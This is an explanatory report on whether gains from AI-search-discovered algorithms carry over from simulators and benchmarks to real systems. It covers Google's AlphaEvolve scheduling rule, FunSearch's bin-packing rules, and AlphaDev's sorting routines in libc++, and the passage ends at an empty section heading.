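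Google's release of the pre-trained network made new tests possible, mainly the San Diego team's updated study. The team also converted Google's 7-nanometre Ariane design into standard file formats and published it, so others can repeat those tests. But Cheng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* article was fully available. Goldie and colleagues say that a second team at Google replicated the article's results before the code was released. No outside group can replicate the results for the five TPU blocks without access to their designs.

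## Did AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule save as much in Google's data centres as in simulation?

Google says that the savings in its data centres confirmed its simulator's results. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the data centres' computing capacity. But Google has not published the figure that the simulator predicted, so outsiders cannot calculate the difference between the two.

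### Packing jobs in two dimensions

A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* by Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues. Every job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory, and a machine can accept the job only if it has enough of both.

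Suppose a machine has 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and it holds eight jobs that each take 4 cores and 8 GB. The jobs use all the cores but leave 64 GB of memory free. No other job can use that memory, because every job also needs cores. Free capacity that no job can use is called a stranded resource. Four of these jobs and four that each take 4 cores and 24 GB would have filled the machine exactly.

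Computer scientists call this problem vector bin packing. The machines are bins, the jobs are items, and each item has a size in more than one dimension, which in AlphaEvolve's task were CPU and memory. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, had evolved rules for the simpler one-dimensional problem. In a data centre, jobs also arrive and leave all the time, as in the version studied in *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026). The scheduler must place each job without knowing which will come next.

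A simple rule called best fit puts each job on the machine where it leaves the least room, while worst fit chooses the machine with the most room. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2017), a blog summary of the Borg paper of the same name, says that best fit leaves too little room for bursts of work and for users who misjudge what their jobs need. Borg's designers used a hybrid, which packed jobs about 5% more efficiently than best fit. A further 0.7% is a smaller gain, but AlphaEvolve had to improve on a rule that Google was already using.

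### How the rule scores a machine

Novikov and colleagues published the rule in full. Let *c* be the CPU that a job needs, divided by the CPU that is free on a machine, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, ranks first. Take a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, and three machines that could run it:

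| Machine | Free before | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 | 4 cores, 48 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| C | 5 cores, 20 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.60 | 1 core, 4 GB |

The first two terms, *c* + *m*, penalise machines that the job would nearly fill. The other two penalise machines where the job would take unequal shares of the free CPU and memory. They add up to 2 when the shares are equal, 2.5 when one is twice the other, and 4.25 when one is four times the other.

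The rule picks machine B because it has room to spare and its free capacity has the same proportions as the job, 4 GB per core. Machine A has more free memory, but placing the job there would raise its free memory per free core from 8 GB to 12 GB, making stranded memory more likely. Best fit would have chosen machine C, which also has the right proportions, but the job would leave it with only 1 free core and 4 GB, too little for many other jobs.

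A severe mismatch outweighs the first two terms in the formula, because they can never total more than 2, while the mismatch terms have no upper limit. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, a machine scores worse than any machine whose two shares are equal, even one that the job would fill completely.

Among machines with matching proportions, the emptiest scores highest, as in worst fit. An idle machine with 32 cores and 128 GB would score −2.25 for this job, higher than all three machines in the table. If used alone, the rule would therefore spread jobs across idle machines, although operators like to keep some machines empty for very large jobs.

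However, Novikov and colleagues write that Borg weighs other objectives alongside the rule. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works for virtual machines (VMs), the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. Borg compares the possible machines on one criterion at a time, such as spreading tasks out so that a single failure cannot stop them all, and moves to the next criterion only to break ties. Packing comes near the end of the list. Novikov and colleagues do not report where AlphaEvolve's rule comes in this order or how often it determines the choice of machine.

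### From the simulator to the fleet

An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved the rule from the one Google had in production. A simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate on historical snapshots of workloads and machine capacity from across the fleet. The chosen rule then beat the production rule on held-out data from recent workloads, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet.

The held-out test guards against a rule that works well only on the snapshots used in the search. Because the test data were recent, it also gives some evidence of whether the rule can cope as workloads change. But the researchers presumably ran the test in the same simulator, which would have repeated any error in how it scored this particular rule. Only measurements in the live data centres could expose such an error.

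Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout "confirmed the simulator results". On average, the rule continuously recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. In their May 2025 announcement, they said the rule had been in production for more than a year, so Google evidently found it worth keeping.

### What Google has not published

The most important missing number is the saving the simulator predicted. If that was 0.8%, the rule delivered nearly all of the expected gain. If it was 1.4%, the rule delivered half. Someone could describe either result as confirmation, because the new rule beat the old one both in the simulator and in production.

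Novikov and colleagues also do not explain how they measured the 0.7%, which could refer to CPU, memory or some combination of the two. They do not describe a control group of machines that stayed on the old rule, so it is unclear how they estimated the resources that would otherwise have been stranded. They give no error range and do not report whether the saving was similar in every cluster.

Nobody outside Google has checked the result, and nobody could without the workload records and the simulator. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and this commercial interest makes an independent check more valuable, though it is no reason to assume the figure is wrong.

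Google's later posts do not fill these gaps. A Google Cloud post repeats the 0.7%. In May 2026, a year after the announcement, Novikov and colleagues described newer uses of AlphaEvolve, including chip circuits, rules for managing caches, and a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, but they gave no new measurement of the scheduling rule. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) does not give one either. The public evidence for the saving is still essentially one paragraph in the 2025 white paper.

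### A better-documented change to the same scheduler

Google has published much more about NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling), another change to Borg. Engineers designed it without an AI search system, although it relies on a machine-learning model. Its published results include simulations and production measurements.

NILAS is designed to empty machines by grouping VMs that will finish at about the same time. The machine-learning model predicts how long each VM will last, and NILAS favours machines whose existing VMs are predicted to last at least as long as the new one. It also updates its predictions as VMs run. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a new VM has a predicted lifetime of 0.2 days, but if it is still running after a day, the model predicts that it will last another four. Without these updates, a long-lived VM wrongly predicted to be short-lived could keep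 a machine occupied long after it should have been empty.

A second algorithm, LAVA (Lifetime Aware VM Allocation), takes the opposite approach. On machines that hold long-lived VMs, it fills the gaps with VMs expected to last at most a tenth as long. These will probably finish first and so won't keep the machine occupied any longer.

Ling and colleagues simulated both algorithms on seven weeks of records from 24 pools of machines. Compared with the production scheduler, NILAS increased the share of empty machines by an average of 6.1 percentage points and LAVA by 6.5. An earlier algorithm from Microsoft, which predicts each VM's lifetime only once, managed 5.0. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, make clear that LAVA's advantage over NILAS comes only from simulations. The production results are all for NILAS:

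| Where NILAS ran | Increase in empty machines (percentage points) | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1, half of a pool | 2.3 | p = 0.01 |
| Pilot 2, half of a pool | 2.7 | p < 0.01 |
| Pilot 3, half of a pool | 9.2 | p < 0.01 |
| Pilot 4, a whole pool | 4.9 | 95% interval: 0.54 to 9.2 |
| Pilot 5, a whole pool of another VM type | 6.1 | 95% interval: 1.9 to 10.0 |
| Whole fleet, one VM type | 4 | None given |

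Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if NILAS had no effect. All five pilots showed an improvement that chance is unlikely to explain, which is good evidence that the simulator's prediction was right about the direction of the effect.

The size of the gain is less certain. The fleet-wide increase of 4 points is about two-thirds of the 6.1 in the simulation. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of machines and different periods. The published simulation also used records from May and June 2024, after NILAS had first gone into production. Ling and colleagues still write that the fleet-wide data "confirmed our simulation numbers". Since researchers at Google used "confirmed" for figures this far apart, the same word in the AlphaEvolve paper doesn't guarantee a close match between simulation and deployment.

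### Why stranded capacity is hard to measure

Workloads and capacity change constantly, so simply comparing a pool before and after a change could mislead. In three pilots, Ling and colleagues therefore split each pool in two and used NILAS on only one half. This worked for counting empty machines, but their measure of stranded resources is accurate only for whole pools.

To measure the effect on stranding, Ling and colleagues switched a whole pool to NILAS and used a statistical model to predict how much would have been stranded without it. They estimated that NILAS reduced stranded CPU by 3% (95% interval 0.49% to 5.5%) and stranded memory by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%). They treat each percentage point of reduction as 1% of capacity.

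The uncertainty for one pool was about 2.5 points either way, too large to detect an effect as small as AlphaEvolve's 0.7%. If the errors in different pools were independent and of similar size, averaging 13 pools would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.7 points. Google could therefore measure such a small saving across a large fleet. But averaging would not remove the effect of a change that affected every pool at once, such as a shift in the kinds of jobs that customers run.

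Other changes to the scheduler could also make the rule's savings harder to measure. AlphaEvolve's rule was in production by May 2024, and NILAS had started running early that year. If both ran on some of the same machines, a before-and-after comparison could credit one with savings that came from the other. Novikov and colleagues may have corrected for such overlaps, but they do not describe how.

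Even a production figure for stranding can depend on a simulation. Ling and colleagues start from a pool's current state, simulate the arrival of a typical mix of VMs until no more will fit, and count the remaining capacity as stranded. If Google measured AlphaEvolve's rule in the same way, the 0.7% is an estimate of how much more work the machines could hold, not a count of extra jobs completed. An unrealistic mix of simulated jobs could then bias both the prediction and the measurement meant to check it.

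### Why the simulator may have been a good proxy

Despite these gaps, AlphaEvolve's simulator probably predicted the saving reasonably well. It used records of real workloads, so its builders did not have to guess what sizes of job would arrive or in what combinations. The quantity it had to predict was also fairly simple, because a job fits on a machine if the machine has enough free CPU and memory. AlphaChip's proxy cost, by contrast, has to predict the results of hours of later design work.

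Ling and colleagues checked their simulator against production and found that its CPU utilisation was within 1.59% of the real figure on average. They attribute most of the error to machines that Google added to or removed from the pools. The error is larger than AlphaEvolve's saving, but much of it would probably cancel out when comparing the old and new rules. Novikov and colleagues do not report a similar check, and the two teams may have used different simulators.

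The simplicity of AlphaEvolve's rule also helps. It has only four terms and no adjustable constants, so there is little room for it to overfit to the historical snapshots. Engineers can also check unusual cases by hand and see, for example, that a job requesting no CPU would make the formula divide by zero. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and its code was easier for engineers to understand, debug and deploy.

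A mistake in the rule would do limited harm, because Borg first finds the machines with enough resources for a job and the rule only ranks those machines. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that Borg had ruled out. This makes the rule safer to deploy, but the evidence that it saves capacity still has to come from measurement.

A simulator of this kind can still give wrong results if it leaves out part of the real scheduler. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, NILAS came close to the theoretical maximum number of empty machines when it had perfect predictions, started with an empty cluster and took priority over every other criterion. Its gains were smaller under realistic conditions, where old VMs still occupied the machines and other criteria came first. A simulator that ignored those conditions would have overstated the gain from AlphaEvolve's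 rule too. Live operation can also reveal faults in the installation. In one early deployment of NILAS, monitoring showed that the scheduler was calling the prediction model incorrectly.

An average saving of 0.7% could also hide clusters where the new rule does worse than the old one. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, used an LLM to design rules for deciding which requests to admit to a batch on a graphics processor. Rules selected for their average gain beat first-come, first-served by about 30% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. The same approach was more reliable for packing VMs, which is closer to AlphaEvolve's task. The evolved rules used fewer machines on average than the baseline, a standard tight-packing rule, even across the 5% of workloads where they compared worst with it. But that baseline was probably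 easier to beat than the rule Google already had in production.

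## Do evolved packing and scheduling rules hold on other workloads?

Evolved rules usually keep their advantage on new data that resemble the data used in the search, but often lose it when the items or bins change size. FunSearch's bin-packing rules are the best-studied example. Other researchers reproduced the gains on the original kinds of data. But on a wider collection of test problems, none of the five evolved rules they tried did as well on average as best fit, a simple rule described in 1973.

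### Packing items as they arrive

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each item into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A data-centre scheduler faces a two-dimensional version of this problem, with CPU and memory as the dimensions.

The two standard rules are first fit, which puts each item in the oldest bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin with enough room. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and items of 5, 7, 3 and 5 arrive in that order. Under either rule, the first 5 goes into bin 1 and the 7 goes into bin 2. First fit then puts the 3 in bin 1. This leaves 2 units free in bin 1 and 3 in bin 2, so the last 5 needs a third bin. Best fit puts the 3 in bin 2, which fills it, and the last 5 then fills bin 1.

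### FunSearch's results

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used FunSearch to look for a better packing rule. Each candidate was a short function that scored every bin for the incoming item, and a fixed program then put the item in the highest-scoring bin. The search started from best fit and scored each candidate by how many bins it used on a set of training problems.

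Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for two kinds of data. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes the settings. One rule, called the OR rule below, came from 20 problems modelled on the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems. Each problem has 120 items, with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100, and bins that hold 150. The other, the Weibull rule, came from five problems of 5,000 items each, with bins that hold 100. The item sizes average about 40 and follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that Romera-Paredes and colleagues say is similar to those found in many real scheduling problems.

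The table shows the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum. OR1 to OR4 contain increasing numbers of items.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

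With 100,000 Weibull items, the minimum is roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeds that by about 1,500 bins, and the evolved rule by only about 12.

This evaluator makes no error on the problems it scores, because it packs the items and counts the bins. Any gap between its scores and deployed performance has to come from a difference in workload, for example if real items have different sizes or are later removed from their bins. The test sets in the table are held-out workloads, but their items follow the same distributions as the training problems. They show that the rules still work with more items, but they don't test other item sizes.

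### Why the rules work

The OR rule exploits the absence of items smaller than 20. Suppose one bin has 60 units free, another has 85, and an item of 50 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which is too small for any item. The OR rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 35. If an item of 58 arrives next, the OR rule puts it in the first bin, leaving 2, while best fit has to put it in the second bin, leaving 27. Both rules end with 37 free units across the two bins, but later items can use 35 of them under the OR rule and only 27 under best fit.

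Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this general strategy, and Herrmann and Pallez worked out the details. The OR rule is a list of eleven conditions on the space that would remain in a bin after an item is added. If the item would leave 7 units or fewer, the rule accepts the tight fit. Otherwise it puts the item in the oldest bin that would still have more than 21 units free. It never leaves a gap between those two values, so several of the conditions have no effect.

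The Weibull rule was much harder to explain. Its formula subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin in the list from each bin's score, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez could explain the rule only by running it on 50,000 items and comparing each decision with that of worst fit, which picks the emptiest bin in use. They found that it roughly follows the same strategy. It takes a perfect fit if there is one, then the emptiest bin if that would leave more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 is not in the code. Only about 8% of items in this distribution are smaller than 20 units, so small gaps usually stay empty here too.

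Both rules therefore need a workload with few small items but many items overall, because they leave bins partly empty for suitable items that may arrive later. On problems like those in the OR sets, Herrmann and Pallez found that the OR rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average with 500 items, but more bins than best fit with fewer than 90 items. The Weibull rule did even worse on short problems.

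When small items are common, evolved packing rules have little room to improve on first fit and best fit. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 proof for item sizes spread evenly from zero up to a limit of half a bin or less. On such items, first fit and best fit almost certainly waste less than a fixed amount of space, however many items arrive.

### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez reduced the strategy to a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The rule puts an item in the bin it fits most tightly if that leaves no more than about *a* units free. Otherwise, it uses first fit, best fit or worst fit among the bins that would still have at least *b* units free, and opens a new bin if no such bin exists.

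With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the first-fit version used 0.71% fewer bins than the OR rule and 2.71% fewer than best fit. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, the worst-fit version used 0.12% fewer than the Weibull rule and 3.39% fewer than best fit. The differences from the evolved rules are small, but finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million LLM samples. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing that a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

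Herrmann and Pallez also object to the baseline. Best fit uses no information about which item sizes will arrive, whereas FunSearch selected its rules for one known distribution. A rule designed by hand for the same distribution would have been a tougher baseline, but they found no earlier research on packing items from either of these distributions. They accept that they may have missed some, or that someone may have solved the problem without publishing. FunSearch's rules do improve on best fit, but part of the gain comes from knowing the distribution, which any method could use.

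### Tests on other sizes and distributions

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five classic ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch, one for Weibull data and two for OR data. The other two came from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, which also trained on Weibull data. Many of the datasets came from research on packing with all items known in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items into a random order.

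Best fit had the lowest average, using 5.85% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the OR rule came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every dataset and averaged 113% more bins than the minimum. One of those datasets also drew its items from a Weibull distribution, with bins of capacity 100, but the distribution had different settings from the training data.

The original gains held up. Sim and colleagues reran the OR rule on OR1 to OR4 and got the published figures. On new Weibull problems of 5,000 items, the Weibull rule used 0.69% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.14% for best fit. On problems of 1,000 items its lead was much smaller, with 3.66% compared with 4.63% for best fit.

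Evolved rules also came first on two of the 12 datasets. FunSearch's other OR rule came first on a dataset with bin capacities of 100 to 150, close to its training capacity of 150. A rule from Evolution of Heuristics came first on the Weibull dataset where FunSearch's rule came last. Training on similar data therefore helped only one of these two rules on the Weibull dataset, and the training scores would not have shown which.

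In another experiment, Sim and colleagues kept item sizes between 20 and 100, as in the OR data, but searched for orders of arrival that favoured one rule over the rest. They generated 100 such problems for each of nine rules and tested each rule on the problems designed to favour the others. The two OR rules came within 1% of the winner on 20% and 28% of these, compared with 12% for best fit. On the 12 independent datasets, best fit did better, at 40%, compared with 30% and 27% for the OR rules. Relative to best fit, the OR rules performed better on unusual orders of arrival than on unusual sizes.

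Adjusting the numbers inside the evolved rules did not help much. Sim and colleagues used a standard tuning program on five new problems per rule, drawn from the original distribution. Average results across the 12 datasets changed by no more than 2.5%. On OR4, the tuned OR rule used 5.16% more bins than the minimum, up from 2.47% before tuning. Best fit used 4.94% more. Five problems may have been too few to set so many thresholds. The experiment didn't test whether tuning a rule on a new workload would adapt it to that workload.

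Herrmann and Pallez tested their two-threshold rule on other workloads by varying the item distribution and bin capacity, choosing new thresholds each time. The best version of their rule beat the classic and evolved rules on every distribution they tried. On one distribution, the Weibull rule did so badly that its results did not fit on the graph. The two-threshold strategy carried over to other workloads with many items and few small ones, but it needed different thresholds.

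With the wrong thresholds, the rule can use many more bins than necessary. If all the items are smaller than *b*, it may leave nearly *b* units empty in every bin. Herrmann and Pallez show that it can then use up to *c* / (*c* − *b*) times the optimal number of bins, where *c* is the bin capacity. For *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, that is up to 19% more bins than optimal, about seven times the 2.71% that the rule saves on the right workload.

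### The case for specialised rules

An operator who packs the same kind of items every day doesn't need a rule that works on 12 academic datasets. Best fit ranked first in the study by Sim and colleagues, so it is a sensible choice for an unknown workload, but a specialised rule could still be better for a known one. A fair test of such a rule uses later data from the workload it was designed for. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, for example, passed a test on recent workloads from Google's own data centres.

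Evidence from caching supports this view. A cache keeps recently used data in fast storage, and when it is full, a rule decides what to remove. In *VULCAN* (forthcoming, April 2027), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues ran 17 such rules on recordings of storage requests from 106 customers, one recording each. No rule was best for even half of the customers, so using one rule for everyone would give most of them a worse result than another rule would. The leading rules also changed with the size of the cache.

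Vulcan uses an LLM to search for a rule for each "instance", a combination of workload, hardware and objective. The LLM writes only the function that makes the decision, in a restricted language that prevents memory errors and endless loops. This makes a new rule safer to install without human review, but does not guarantee that it will perform well. Dwivedula and colleagues report that specialised rules cut the share of requests that miss the cache by up to half on some instances.

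A single general rule was sometimes enough. For renting cheap but unreliable cloud machines, one such rule beat every baseline tested, with savings up to 4.9 times as large. Whether to specialise depends on how much the best decision differs between workloads, and developers can find out by testing each candidate rule on every workload.

A specialised rule also needs a workload that stays the same, or an operator who notices when it changes and runs a new search. Suppose a rule uses 3% fewer bins than best fit on its intended workload and 20% more after a shift. If the two workloads are the same size, the rule uses more bins overall than best fit once it spends more than 3/23 of its time (about 13%) on the wrong one. An operator who checks the workload every week can take that risk more easily than one who never checks.

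New searches have become cheaper. Sim and colleagues quote an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment, while the newer searches in *Let the Barbarians In* cost $30 or less. Retuning a rule with two thresholds costs almost nothing. The operator still has to collect new data and test the new rule, and the workload may have changed again by then.

### Renting cheap cloud machines

*Let the Barbarians In* presents ten case studies, including several scheduling problems. One concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal ones but that the provider can take back at any time. A job with a deadline can save money by using them, but each interruption adds set-up time, and a job that falls too far behind must move to a full-price machine.

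The baseline rule, Uniform Progress, comes from a 2024 paper and keeps the job on a steady schedule. The best evolved rule also considers how long spot machines have recently stayed available. It waits longer for a spot machine when availability is high and rising, and moves to a full-price machine sooner when availability is falling.

Cheng and colleagues scored candidates in the simulator from the 2024 paper, which replays records of when spot machines were available. They rejected any rule that missed a deadline. To limit overfitting, they gave the search only 30% of the records, then tested the final rule on the full set. Average cost was 5.9% lower than with Uniform Progress. The full set included the records used in the search, so the saving on unseen records may be slightly smaller. Testing only on the other 70% would have measured that saving directly.

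The gain depended on the search program. Cheng and colleagues ran three search programs three times with each of two LLMs. Only GEPA's rules beat Uniform Progress on average, while the rules from the other two programs cost 3% to 11% more. GEPA's results with the better LLM varied little between runs, so its lead was not due to one lucky run, but every run used the same collection of records.

Two other experiments by Cheng and colleagues concern overfitting. In the first, they scored candidates on only one pattern of availability. The resulting rules did worse on unseen workloads, and more varied records reduced the problem. In the second, they varied how much information the LLM received about each result. Savings were 7.7% when it received only the average cost and 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases. With a detailed breakdown of every record, savings fell to 10.2%, a drop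 they attribute to overfitting.

### Balancing load across processors

The program that rebalances work across graphics processors in 1.51 milliseconds serves a type of LLM with many separate parts, called experts, some of which are much busier than others. Cheng and colleagues timed the program itself but used a simulator to estimate how evenly it spread the load. The simulated load came from a dataset of chatbot conversations and another of school mathematics problems.

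The speed will probably carry over to other workloads, because it comes mainly from replacing a slow loop with operations on whole arrays. The balance is less certain. The older program gives each expert in turn to the processor with the least work, while the evolved one sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a fixed zigzag. Take six experts with loads of 20, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and two processors with room for three experts each. The older method gives the processors loads of 23 and 12. The zigzag gives them 25 and 10, because its order stays the same however large the first load is.

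The full program also copies busy experts to share their load, which should make such cases less common. But equal balance on two datasets does not guarantee equal balance on a workload with a few very busy experts. Cheng and colleagues recommend separate validation data and a penalty for long programs to discourage rules that memorise a workload, but they mention neither in their account of this case. They report no trial of the spot-instance rule or the load balancer on a live service.

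### Scheduling a simulated factory

Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, tested an evolved rule under several changed conditions. Their simulated factory has three production lines and automated vehicles that carry parts between machines. The rule assigns products to lines and jobs to vehicles, and decides when vehicles recharge. The simulator combines eight performance measures into a score from 0 to 100.

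An LLM revised the current rule after examining a log of events from that rule's worst run. In the best of five searches, this raised the average score from 62.5 to 78.6, close to the final average of 77.5 across all five.

Li and Li then compared the best evolved rule with conventional schedulers on the same 100 sets of random events, and the evolved rule scored higher on all of them. It also kept its lead, without further search, when they added random equipment faults. This is good evidence that the rule does not depend on one favorable sequence of orders.

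Li and Li ran new searches for a longer production period and for orders arriving at irregular intervals, and the new rules again beat the conventional ones. These results support the case for specialised rules, since the method found a good rule each time conditions changed. They do not show that the original rule would have worked well under the new conditions. All the tests used the same simulated factory, and a real factory could differ in ways that none of the 100 sets of events included.

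## Do benchmark gains in compilers and libraries reach real programs?

Benchmark gains in compilers and libraries can reach real programs, but they are usually much smaller in a whole program than in the benchmark. AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on an accelerator chip) used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaDev, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, cut the time a widely used library takes to sort five numbers by up to about 70%. There seems to be no published measurement of the effect on programs that use the library.

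### Real hardware, chosen conditions

A benchmark runs the finished code on a real processor, so nobody has to model how the processor behaves. But developers still choose the inputs, the machine and the state of the processor's cache. A benchmark that sorts similar arrays thousands of times keeps the code and the data in the cache. In a real program, the same sort may have to fetch its data from main memory, and saving an instruction matters little while the processor waits for that data.

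The position of a program in memory also affects its speed. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, changed two things that should not matter: the total size of the environment variables and the order in which the build process joined the program's compiled files. Environment variables are settings, such as the user's name, that the operating system stores next to a program's working data. Both changes shift code or data to different addresses, which can change what competes for the same place in the cache. These shifts made the same compiler optimisation look helpful in one set-up and harmful in another.

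This is called measurement bias. Like a simulator's design-specific error, it survives averaging over many runs. Developers have to vary the set-up itself.

### How AlphaDev searched for faster sorts

Libraries usually sort a large array by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces, then sorting the smallest pieces with special routines for three, four or five numbers. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev to look for better versions of these routines.

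AlphaDev writes a program one processor instruction at a time. An instruction might copy a number from memory, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. A neural network guides the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. One part of the reward is for sorting the test inputs correctly, and the other is for speed.

For short sorts, the correctness test can cover every case. The behavior of a program that only compares and moves numbers depends only on their order, and three numbers have just 13 possible orderings, counting ties. Six numbers have 4,683 and seven have 47,293. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that, for their sorts of fixed length, testing every sequence of zeros and ones is enough, which reduces the number of tests to 64 for six numbers and 128 for seven.

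AlphaDev's improvements were small, and one of its discoveries saves a single instruction. A standard method for sorting A, B and C first puts B and C in order and later finds the smallest of all three. Since B is already no larger than C, the program only needs to take the smaller of A and B to find the smallest. AlphaDev's sort for three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. Its sort for five has 42 instead of 46, and its sort for four has 28, the same as the human version.

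### Program length as a proxy for speed

Counting instructions is much quicker than timing a program, so Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether instruction count could be used as a substitute for running time. They timed correct programs of various lengths found by random search. For routines that sort a fixed number of items, from three to seven, the Pearson correlation between instruction count and running time was at least 0.98.

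Program length failed as a proxy for running time in routines that accept lists of different lengths. Mankowitz and colleagues report a correlation between the two of 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where shorter programs tended to be slower. These routines contain branches, where the program jumps to different instructions depending on the data. A single run skips some of the instructions, so program length is a poor measure of how much work the processor does.

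AlphaDev therefore used real timings for the routines with branches, and its programs took 4% to 6% less time than the human ones. For a programming-contest problem, it found a 29-instruction program that took 12% less time than a 13-instruction human solution, because the program used additions and subtractions instead of slow multiplications. A search that minimised length would probably not have chosen it.

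During its search, AlphaDev used a neural network to estimate each program's running time and measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Each measurement ran a program on 10,000 random inputs. After training, Mankowitz and colleagues compared the final programs on 100 machines using the fifth percentile of the timings, meaning only one measurement in twenty was faster. They chose it because cache misses and interruptions by other programs can only make a run slower. The fifth percentile gives a precise comparison under good conditions, but it leaves out delays that are common in production.

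### The gains in libc++

Mankowitz and colleagues translated AlphaDev's three fixed-length sorts into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. LLVM's reviewers accepted the change, which Gelmi (2022) describes in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. For sorting five numbers, the team used a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++ code.

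The table shows the change in sorting time on LLVM's own benchmark, so negative figures are improvements. Skylake is a type of Intel processor and Zen 2 is one of AMD's. The integers are 32-bit, and floats are numbers with a fractional part.

| Items sorted | Integers, Skylake | Integers, ARMv8 | Integers, Zen 2 | Floats, Skylake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.1% | +4.0% | No clear change | −7.4% |
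| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change | +1.2% |

The gain shrinks quickly as arrays grow, because a large sort spends most of its time splitting the array, a step AlphaDev did not change. The article's main text gives an improvement of about 1.7% for more than 250,000 items, but that is among the better results. The average improvement at 262,144 items, across three processors and three types of number, is 0.9%, counting the unclear result as zero. Sorting floats on Skylake became slightly slower at most sizes from 16 items upwards.

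The first row happens to test for measurement bias, because a single item needs no sorting and the new routines cannot have changed the time it takes. Yet some of the differences in that row are several per cent, with p-values that round to zero. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to noise, but a difference that persists over many runs is more likely to be measurement bias. A fixed error of a fraction of a nanosecond cannot explain a 70% gain. It is a reason for caution about a 1% gain on a single processor, although large sorts were slightly faster in most of the nine combinations.

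Much of the gain also came from a weak baseline. The old libc++ routines had not changed for over a decade, and they used branches. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often on random data. AlphaDev's routines are branchless, using conditional copies instead of jumps. Human experts already had branchless sorts, and AlphaDev's version for four numbers is no shorter than theirs, but it still took 57% to 75% less time than the old libc++ routine. Switching to a known branchless method would probably have produced most of this gain without AI search.

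LLVM's record of the submitted patch describes tests on random integers. Real data are often partly sorted, which makes branches easier to predict, so the old routines may do better in practice than in these tests.

### Later tests of the sorts

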